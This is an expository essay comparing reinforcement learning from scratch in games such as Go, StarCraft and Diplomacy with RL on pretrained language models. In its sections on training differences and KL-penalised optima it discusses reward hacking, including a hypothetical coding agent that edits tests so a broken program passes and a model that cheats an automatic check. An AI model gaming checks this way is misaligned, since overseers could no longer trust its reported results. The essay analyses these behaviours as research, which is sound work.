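# Reinforcement learning from scratch in games and on pretrained language models: where the comparison holds and where it fails

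## Training by reward from scratch and on a pretrained language model

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned higher rewards. Researchers developed much of it on games, starting with checkers and backgammon. In the 2010s they combined it with deep neural networks, and the resulting programs learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. They then applied the combination to Go, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol. RL has since become a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

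AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, began RL with random network weights, while a language model begins RL after training on a very large body of mostly human text. People who worry about what language models might do often reason from the long record of game agents. Whether they should depends a good deal on what each kind of training does at each step.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

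RL treats training as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent receives a state, which is its information about the situation, and picks an action. The environment returns a new state and sometimes a numerical reward. Training changes the policy, which is the rule that turns the state into probabilities over actions. Here the policy is a neural network. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

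The mathematics relies mainly on two more quantities. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its current policy. The advantage of an action is how much more or less reward the agent can expect if it takes that action first and then follows the policy. In an online overview of RL for language models, Wolfe gives the objective as maximizing the expected total reward over episodes that the policy itself generates. The learner therefore produces its own training data and cannot learn from actions it never tries.

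### One training cycle of AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2017) describes the clearest example of tabula-rasa RL, which starts from a randomly initialised network and uses no human data. The program's only built-in knowledge of Go was the rules (including how to score a finished game), the grid structure of the board (which the network's shape matched), and the fact that a position means the same thing after a rotation or reflection.

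The network takes as input the positions of both players' stones, now and over the previous seven moves, and whose turn it is. It outputs a list **p** of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. It also outputs a number *v* between −1 and +1, an estimate of whether the player to move will win.

The program plays against itself (self-play). Before each move it runs a Monte-Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations on an internal board. Each simulation moves down the tree from the current position, taking the move with the highest *Q* + *U* at each step. *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability the network gave the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore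 begins with moves the network rates highly and shifts towards those that turn out well. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once and the search updates the averages along the path. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, **π**, and uses them to choose its move. These usually favour much stronger moves than the network's original probabilities, **p**, do.

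A game ends when both sides pass, one side resigns, or the move count reaches 722. The winner's positions get *z* = +1 and the loser's get *z* = −1. There is no other reward, so a half-point win counts as much as a large one.

The program stores every position together with its **π** and its *z*, and training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

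The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The third keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. The reward therefore affects the move probabilities indirectly. Game results improve the network's evaluation of positions, better evaluations improve the search, and the network learns to match the search's moves. The next round of games uses the improved network.

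After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's newest network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network in generating games, 25,000 per iteration. Three days of this produced 4.9 million games and a program that won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero learned in a closed simulator, a training environment in which actions cannot affect anything outside the program.

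### Narrowness, brittleness and the score

The AlphaGo Zero method generalises well, but the networks it produces do not. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one algorithm, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi and Go with almost identical settings, and it beat a leading program in each. However, they trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. None of AlphaGo Zero's 362 outputs represents castling, for example, so it has no way to choose that chess move. Such networks are narrow, meaning that their skill is confined to the tasks they were trained on.

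Brittleness is failure after a small change in a task the agent had mastered. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the Atari game Pong so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which ought to make the game easier. Agents trained with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, averaged 19 and 18 on the ordinary game, where the maximum is 21, but both fell to −15 on the altered one. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), had already explained why. The opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball with a small delay, and agents had learned to use it as a cue for moving their own paddle. That cue disappears when the opponent stands still. An agent trained with a third algorithm, IMPALA, was much weaker on the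 ordinary game but slipped only from 9 to 6. Human players, after 10 to 15 minutes of practice, improved on 13 of the 15 simplified games that Blüml and colleagues gave them.

A system can also earn its reward in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In Kangaroo, another Atari game, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey but also earns points for punching monkeys. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, leaving a safe route to the joey, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. They interpreted this as a sign that the agents had prioritized fighting over the rescue.

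### What a language model has been through before reward

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers adjust the network so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next, over a very large body of mostly human text. The result is a base model, which continues text. In his *RLHF Book*, Nathan Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about which weekday began the year 2009. Human writing is full of people who want things, make plans and give reasons, so a network that predicts it well has learned at least the statistical patterns of these behaviours before any reward training. A policy's prior is the set of probabilities it gives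 to different behaviours before reward training begins. Lambert's intuition is that base models determine most of a final model's potential and that later training mainly draws it out.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next in most training recipes. Developers keep the next-token objective but switch to a small, carefully chosen set of examples, typically a question followed by a good answer, and the model learns to imitate them. This stage uses no reward and doesn't label any answer as bad. Afterwards the model replies to questions like a helpful assistant. That assistant is a persona, a character with connected traits that a language model can simulate.

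Developers use reward from human preferences for qualities that nobody can write a test for, such as tact. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. RL then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting distribution. The preferences do not always come from people. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) built a helpfulness reward model from 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier language model. The company also used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

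### One training cycle of outcome-based RL

In outcome-based RL the reward depends on whether the final result passes a check. DeepSeek-AI's report contains an unusually bare case. The company took a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and trained it by reward alone into a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. (The better-known DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning and preference rewards as well.)

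Each training step begins with 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic. Each question comes with short fixed instructions to reason first and answer second, in separate marked sections. The model writes 16 answers to each question, 512 in all, sampling from its own probabilities so that the answers differ. A program then compares each final answer in mathematics with the known one and runs code on a set of test cases. Answers that follow the required format earn a second reward of equal weight. DeepSeek-AI kept reward models out of this stage, again because of reward hacking.

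The update compares each answer with its siblings. If *r* is an answer's reward, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose, leaving the format reward aside, that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, they earn the same reward, so the check neither raises nor lowers the probability of any answer.

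A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an answer's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value in a single update. A small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, also discourages the policy from moving away from a reference copy. DeepSeek-AI replaced that copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty measured distance from a recent version of the policy instead of the base model.

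DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, which happens to be close to the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depended on the answer and the format but not on the reasoning, which sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

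The terms used for games also apply to language models, with some adjustment. The policy is the language model and the first state is the prompt. Wolfe describes two ways to define an action. Each token can be an action, with the state growing by one token at a time, or the whole answer can be a single action that earns a single reward. Training is more like a game when the model can use tools. If the model's output includes a command, such as to run a program or search the web, other software carries it out and adds the result to the state, and the model continues from there. The check can then be based on what the model has changed, such as whether a repaired program now passes its tests.

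### Four differences at once

The table sets a tabula-rasa game agent beside a typical language-model agent.

| | Game agent (AlphaGo Zero) | Language-model agent after outcome-based RL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights, plus the rules of one game | A base model that has trained on a very large body of mostly human text, often with supervised fine-tuning on top |
| Environment in training | A closed simulator of one game, with exact rules and nothing hidden | Many kinds of task with an automatic check; for agents, also tools such as a code runner or a browser |
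| Source of the goal | The score, which is the same in every game and appears nowhere in the input | An instruction in the input that changes from task to task, with a check behind it during training |
| Where the agent acts after training | The same game under the same rules | Users' files, accounts and websites, on tasks that may resemble nothing in training |

An instructed goal, the kind in the right-hand column, is an objective stated in the agent's input. AlphaGo Zero's input has no place for one.

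Real systems differ on all four rows at once, and in other ways, such as network size and whether they search before acting, so comparing two systems directly can't show which difference explains their behavior. Suppose a coding agent, asked to repair a program, edits the tests so that the broken program passes. No Go program has done anything similar to its scoring rules. The starting point may explain this, since human text contains many stories about cheating on tests. The environment may also explain it, since Go has no move that alters the scoring and AlphaGo Zero never had the opportunity. A third possible explanation is that the coding agent could pass the check without following its instruction, whereas in Go the score is the goal.

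A better study changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Researchers can train two networks with the same architecture on the same game, one on human games and one by self-play, or give a game agent its goal in words. They can also take copies of a single base model and reward them for different things. Each design varies only some rows of the table, so it matters which design produced a given finding.

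It is still unclear which lessons from game agents transfer to language models. A language model trained by reward on coding tests might or might not become a specialist in the way a Go network is, or collapse like the Pong agents if some incidental cue were missing. It is also unclear whether an agent that can read its instructions would treat a flawed check the way the Kangaroo agents treated their points.

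## What reward does to a policy that starts blank and one that starts informed

Reward can only act on behaviours that a network tries, and the network's starting weights determine which ones it tries. Much of the difference between reinforcement learning from scratch in games and on pretrained language models follows from this.

### Only sampled behaviour can earn reward

DeepSeek-AI's update rule is a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the weights directly so that better-than-average outputs become more probable. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the update for a question *x* with *G* sampled answers moves the weights along

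Σᵢ *A*ᵢ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*), for *i* = 1 to *G*

Here *A*ᵢ is the advantage of answer *y*ᵢ, and ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the direction in which that answer's probability rises fastest. The sum includes only answers the policy generated, so an answer it never generated contributes nothing, however good it is. That answer's probability can still change, because all answers share the same weights, but no reward for it guides the change.

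Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, each from 50 options, and a check at the end returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. A blank policy makes each correct choice with probability 1/50, so it succeeds about once in 10¹⁷ tries. At that rate, one success would take an average of nearly 20 billion training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. If pretraining has already raised the probability of each correct choice to one half, the policy succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. With 16 sampled answers per question, about one question in 64 gets at least one correct answer for training to reinforce.

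The other 63 groups contain only failures, so they contribute nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls these zero-advantage groups and notes that they come mostly from the hardest questions, where a model has most to learn.

AlphaGo Zero also started blank, but it avoided the problem because every game of self-play has a winner, even between random players. The first batch of games already carries information about which positions are better, and the opponent never gets far ahead. Easier versions of a task can also give a blank policy early successes to learn from. If the example above needed only one choice, a blank policy would succeed once in 50 tries, and more than a quarter of all groups of 16 would contain a success. A blank start is therefore hopeless only when the reward comes at the end of a long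 chain of choices.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, proved a similar result about reasoning before answering. They define thinking as actions that earn no reward and change nothing in the outside world but alter what the agent does next. In their example, an agent with two possible thought states stands on a line of ten positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Its initial policy always walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of policy improvement, the agent has learned to switch thought state and then walk to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks right immediately, without thinking. Their theorem shows that an improvement step picks a thinking action only if the policy already does better in the thought state that the action leads to. In the example, reward taught the agent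 to switch to a good walking policy it already had.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a policy that starts informed, it matters how much of the starting distribution survives training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked this out for the KL-penalised objective. Write π₀ for the pretrained model, π for the model in training, *r*(*x*) for the reward of output *x*, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

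*J*(π) = Σₓ π(*x*) *r*(*x*) − β Σₓ π(*x*) log [π(*x*) / π₀(*x*)]

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence from the pretrained model. Now define a target distribution

π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives *r*(*x*) = β log [π\*(*x*) / π₀(*x*)] + β log *Z*. Substituting this into *J* makes the π₀ terms cancel and leaves

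*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β Σₓ π(*x*) log [π(*x*) / π\*(*x*)]

The first term does not depend on π. The second is −β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Because that divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, the best policy is π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a compact version of this proof. The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the likelihood.

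On a coding task, a policy might solve the problem honestly, cheat the check, or fail. The first two both pass, so each earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.2, that reward multiplies a behaviour's prior by e⁵, or about 148, before the rescaling.

| Behaviour | Reward | Prior | Prior × exp(reward/β) | Optimum | Optimum from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 0.30 | 44.5 | 0.953 | 0.498 |
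| Cheating the check | 1 | 0.01 | 1.48 | 0.032 | 0.498 |
| Failure | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.015 | 0.003 |

Honest solutions are thirty times as common as cheating both before and after training. The two earn the same reward, so that ratio comes entirely from pretraining. With a uniform prior over the three behaviours, half of all attempts would cheat after training. Even that prior overstates how often a blank policy would succeed or cheat, since a randomly initialised network would almost never write either a solution or a cheat. In the persona selection model, which extends this reasoning from single behaviours to character, later training selects among characters that pretraining supplied.

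But reward can overcome the prior. If cheating earned 0.68 more than the honest solution, the honest solution would lose its thirty-to-one advantage. The problem is worse on tasks the model can't solve honestly. With priors of 0.01 for cheating and 0.99 for failure, cheating rises from 1% of attempts to 60% under the same formula. So a prior that strongly favours honest work protects best against cheating on tasks where honest work often succeeds.

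### Without the penalty

As β shrinks, the optimum moves towards pure reward maximisation. At that limit, the policy produces only the output with the highest reward, or only the tied outputs if there are several. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They argue that RL is a poor formal framework for fine-tuning language models because even a perfect reward function would reduce the model to a few best outputs.

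In the worked example, removing the penalty takes failure to zero at the optimum, but the formula no longer determines the split between honest solutions and cheating, because every mixture of the two earns 1. The split then depends on the path of training. In the simplest policy, which has one adjustable score per behaviour and turns the scores into probabilities, the average policy-gradient update to a score equals the behaviour's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. The average reward starts at 0.31, so at first the honest solution's score rises by 0.30 × 0.69 = 0.207 units for every 0.0069 that cheating's score rises, and honest solutions become even more common relative to cheating. In real networks, behaviours share weights and each update uses a finite sample, so a chance run of early cheats could lead training to favour cheating instead.

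KL penalties in outcome-based RL are usually weak. DeepSeek-AI used a weak one and also kept replacing the reference copy. If each stage reached its optimum, replacing the copy would apply the multiplication again from the new starting point. In the worked example, a second stage would cut failure from 0.015 to about 0.0001 and leave the thirty-to-one ratio unchanged. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which uses the Bayesian reading to analyse the safety of pretrained models, notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training early. So the formula is best treated as an idealisation. In actual runs, the prior probably stays influential more because training is limited in length and the policy samples its own data than because of the penalty.

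### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't assume a system trained to maximize a formula like *J* seeks reward itself. In policy gradient methods, he argued, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent that earns reward for putting away rubbish becomes more inclined to spot rubbish and pick it up. Thoughts about the reward itself grow stronger only if the agent was already having them when it acted. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward, and he doesn't expect deep RL to produce one by default.

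Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because it selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that heads for red things scores exactly as well as one that heads for the goal. Training on reward alone can't separate them, for the same reason it couldn't separate the honest solution from the cheat in the table.

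Turner's argument has two limits. The first is that he restricts it to policy gradients without a model of the environment. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, reports an objection from the essayist Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. AlphaGo Zero is at least close to such a case, since before every move its search compares continuations by their estimated chance of winning, which is what it was rewarded for. The second is that Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model. Part of his argument is that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward to reinforce, but a pretrained language model has been trained on a lot of text about reward, including how AI systems earn it, so such thoughts have some probability from the first step.

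### One example, wrong labels and random rewards

If reward mainly reweights behaviors the model learned in pretraining, a small or even meaningless reward signal should sometimes produce a large gain. Researchers have tested this in several ways.

Like AlphaGo Zero, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without first imitating human demonstrations, but it started from a pretrained model that could already solve some of the AIME problems. DeepSeek-AI had a similar motive for leaving out supervised fine-tuning, since it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration. During training the model wrote longer and longer answers, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often while rechecking its work, though pretraining text is already full of people checking their work.

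Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to one problem, repeated it to fill each batch of 128, and sampled 8 answers per copy. With one well-chosen problem, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style questions. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it gave the same accuracy. Accuracy rose in algebra, geometry and number theory, although a single problem cannot contain all the material the test covers in those areas.

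Another of Wang and colleagues' problems asks for the speed of the wind on a sail, and its last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. The base model already got the earlier steps right most of the time. After training on this problem, accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.8% with the official answer, 12.8, and 73.4% with the more accurate 12.7. When Wang and colleagues changed the answer to 929725, which the model would practically never write, accuracy still reached 64.4%. An entropy bonus, which encourages varied output, gave 63.4% with no reward for answers.

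Much of this gain may not come from better mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that, whether they trained on one problem or the full set, a large part of it came from correcting the format of the base model's answers, though some problems, including the sail problem, produced clear gains beyond that. The effect also varies between models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 40.8% to only 45.8% with one problem and to 43.2% with the full set. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single designed mathematics problem can also improve a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology, which is hard to explain unless the model already had the knowledge.

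In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and assigned rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 (the same test), compared with 29.1 with true rewards. The paper's conference version attributes this gain to the clipping rule in the update, which can make behaviours that were already likely even more likely, even when the reward carries no information.

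Others doubt that the model's reasoning improved at all. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also blames contamination, and traces how training on spurious rewards activates memorised answers inside the network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects this explanation, at least for its own experiments, because its training data appears in none of the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the output is.

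The baseline is also in question. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team report that an irrelevant prompt improves the model's MATH-500 result before any RL by 19.4% over the default prompt, and that the random-reward gains don't generalise to models outside the Qwen family. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat careful prompting, which requires no training, before anyone credits it with better reasoning. These accounts differ on the mechanism, but in all of them the random reward taught no mathematics, and the ability (or the memorised answer) was already in the model. The Qwen results are therefore good evidence that RL can elicit what a model already contains, but weak evidence about what an informative reward does over a long run.

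### Giving the base model more attempts

A more direct test is to let the base model try each problem many times. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. RL-trained models scored higher when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

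This fits the sampling argument well. Training reinforces the correct answers that turn up often and, with a limited number of samples, lets the rare ones become rarer. Yue and colleagues tried a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which could have helped preserve the rare ones, but pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. Raising the randomness of the RL-trained model's output to match the base model's didn't close the gap either.

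At large *k*, a model may get a correct answer by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for some of the hardest solved problems. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6. This sample is small. The programming results showed the same pattern and are stronger evidence, because guessing code that passes every test is nearly impossible.

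Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where in an answer the gain from RL arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by RL, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. These tokens made up about 4% of the text and raised accuracy to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain alone.

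Another of their tests complicates the case for elicitation. Power sampling makes a base model favour answers to which it already assigns high probability. If RL only sharpened those probabilities, power sampling should have matched it. But power sampling added 2.35 points for this model on MATH-500, where RL added 13, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, they got 14.74%, well short of 18.44%. So the base model could write most of a good solution but chose the wrong token at a small number of points, and RL had taught the RL-trained model which token to choose there.

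### Whether reward can add ability

Cai and colleagues accept Yue and colleagues' diagnosis and try to work around the problem. They give a model 256 attempts at each problem, pick 10 problems it rarely solves and 10 it narrowly fails to solve, and have a stronger model write worked solutions to those 20. They briefly fine-tune the model on these solutions with supervised learning, then train it with ordinary RL. They repeat the cycle three times. Averaged over five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while RL without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

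In this design, the model gains the new ability by imitating a teacher. The teacher's solutions make a correct answer probable enough to turn up in a sample, and RL makes it reliable. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained to imitate a stronger one outperformed its base model at every *k*. Neither result shows that reward alone can produce a new ability. As evidence that it can, Cai and colleagues cite earlier research in which longer, carefully controlled RL widened the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether scaling up RL would eventually overtake the base model.

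The sampling argument is consistent with longer training producing new skill. In the task with ten choices, if practice on easier questions that share some of the same steps raises the probability of each right choice from 0.5 to 0.7, the whole chain succeeds about once in 35 tries instead of once in 1,000. Correct chains then appear often enough to earn reward, which raises the probabilities further, and problems that were out of reach become usable for training. This only works if the easier questions exist and share steps with the harder ones. Self-play automatically gives a Go program roughly this kind of progression from easier to harder problems.

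Some of the dispute is about what counts as new. A randomly initialised Go network gives every legal move some probability, so in a strict sense every game that AlphaGo Zero later played was already in its starting distribution. But the chance of a random network playing such a game is negligible, so nobody concludes that training merely elicited AlphaGo Zero's skill. Yue and colleagues concede the parallel point for text, that with an astronomically large number of attempts even random tokens would eventually produce a correct proof. They therefore measure what a base model can solve within a few hundred or a thousand attempts. By that measure, the RL in their experiments elicited far more than it created, and the same training would have had nothing to elicit from a blank network.

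These experiments used models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems, and mostly gave them problems to answer in a single response. Yue and colleagues suggest that the missing element may be interaction over many turns, where the environment supplies experience the model could not have generated on its own. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message gets information that was in neither its prior nor its own samples. It can then take an action it would have been very unlikely to choose without the message, and if the final check passes, reward reinforces that action too.

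## The same game learned with and without human knowledge

The starting point is one of four differences between AlphaGo Zero and a language-model agent. Researchers have varied it in several games while keeping the rules and scoring the same. Few studies change only the starting point, so it matters what else changed in each one.

### Go

The original AlphaGo was trained in a sequence much like a language model's. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a network to predict the moves of human experts, using 30 million positions according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). RL through self-play then shifted the policy away from predictive accuracy and "towards the correct goal of winning games". AlphaGo Zero skipped the imitation stage. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis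 explained that human knowledge can be too expensive or too unreliable, or may not exist. Silver and colleagues added that even reliable human data may limit how well systems trained on it perform.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that beat Lee Sedol is weaker evidence on this question than it looks. The older program also had an older network design, separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions, and hand-designed input features. It judged positions partly by playing fast simulated games to the end. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of network design by training four networks on the same self-play games. A newer type of layer added over 600 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Merging the two networks into one added about another 600. A 1,200-point lead means winning nearly every game, so the network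 design could explain most of the 100–0 score even if starting from scratch contributed nothing.

For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design for three days to predict human moves in games from the online server KGS, most of them played by amateurs. They then tested this network and the self-play networks on professional games that none of them had trained on.

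| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | 3 days on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| 20 blocks | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| 40 blocks | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better but ended up the weaker player. It started well ahead, but the self-play network defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. According to the text of their paper, the human-trained network was also better at predicting winners, but their error figures favour self-play. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) also puts self-play ahead on this measure, from about 15 hours into training.

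The human-trained network never received any reward, so this experiment compares imitation with RL. It doesn't compare RL from a human start with RL from a blank one. The closest match for that comparison is AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of network, RL algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero but began from human data. Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, and a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11. However, Master also kept the hand-designed features and fast simulated games that Zero dropped, so its human start may not be what held it back. The match does show that a program could surpass the best human players, and the best human-initialised program of the time, without human games.

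AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much human knowledge by itself. After three hours it played greedily for captures, like a beginner. It later found corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL in games, remarks that the progression reminds human players of discovering the same sequences themselves. People learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences, almost at once, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training. Any strong Go player probably acquires some human concepts, however it learned, because the rules make them useful.

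Search helps explain why starting without human knowledge was only a small handicap in Go. AlphaGo Zero's large network reached an Elo of 3,055 when it played its most probable move, and 5,185 when it searched first. The search could use the exact rules, so it improved on the network's moves from the first game. A language model fixing software or browsing the web usually has no exact simulator that takes little compute to run for this kind of search.

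### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies, human data made a large difference. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) describes AlphaStar, an agent that first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of ranked human players, and RL against a league of other agents then took it above 99.8%.

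Human data continued to shape training during the RL stage. A KL penalty kept the policy near the imitation policy. The agent also received descriptions of human strategies, such as the order of a player's first buildings, and small extra rewards for following them. When the researchers trained the agent without any human data, it ended up far weaker than the full version, and they called human data critical to good performance.

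Self-play produces winners and losers in StarCraft as it does in Go, so a lack of reward can't fully explain the difficulty. The researchers attributed it to exploration. An agent has around 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a good strategy takes thousands of steps, whose benefit may only appear minutes later. Weak agents playing each other can win without ever finding such a strategy. AlphaStar also had no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's search, because each player sees only part of the map.

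The ablation used one map, one of the game's three races, and a limited training budget. A longer run might have narrowed the gap. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team battle game Dota 2 in 2019, started from random weights and never imitated human games. But its designers trained the system for ten months with a detailed reward they wrote by hand, which gave points for things like gold and kills. That reward supplied human knowledge about what matters in the game.

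### Diplomacy

Go and StarCraft matches have one winner and one loser, whereas Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each commanding a European power before the First World War. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. An attack usually needs support from another army, often someone else's, so players must cooperate with rivals they may later betray. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

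Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and Brown (2021) trained an agent named DORA from random weights in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. A single turn offers more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders, so an untrained policy would almost never sample a good one. To find good orders, the program took candidates proposed by the network, tried variations on them, and added a variation to the candidates if it would do better against what the other players were likely to do. It then computed an approximate equilibrium among the candidates, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and trained the network towards it.

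In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA reached superhuman performance. In the full seven-player game, one DORA against six copies of an agent built on human games earned less than an even share of the points. One human-based agent against six DORAs did even worse. The researchers concluded that DORA had learned a way of playing that was incompatible with agents bootstrapped from human data, and that self-play alone might never produce superhuman play in the full game.

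The difference comes from what an equilibrium guarantees. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. This is true whichever equilibrium self-play finds, and whether or not people play that way. Once players gain by cooperating, the guarantee disappears, because a strategy that does very well among players who share its conventions can do poorly with players who don't.

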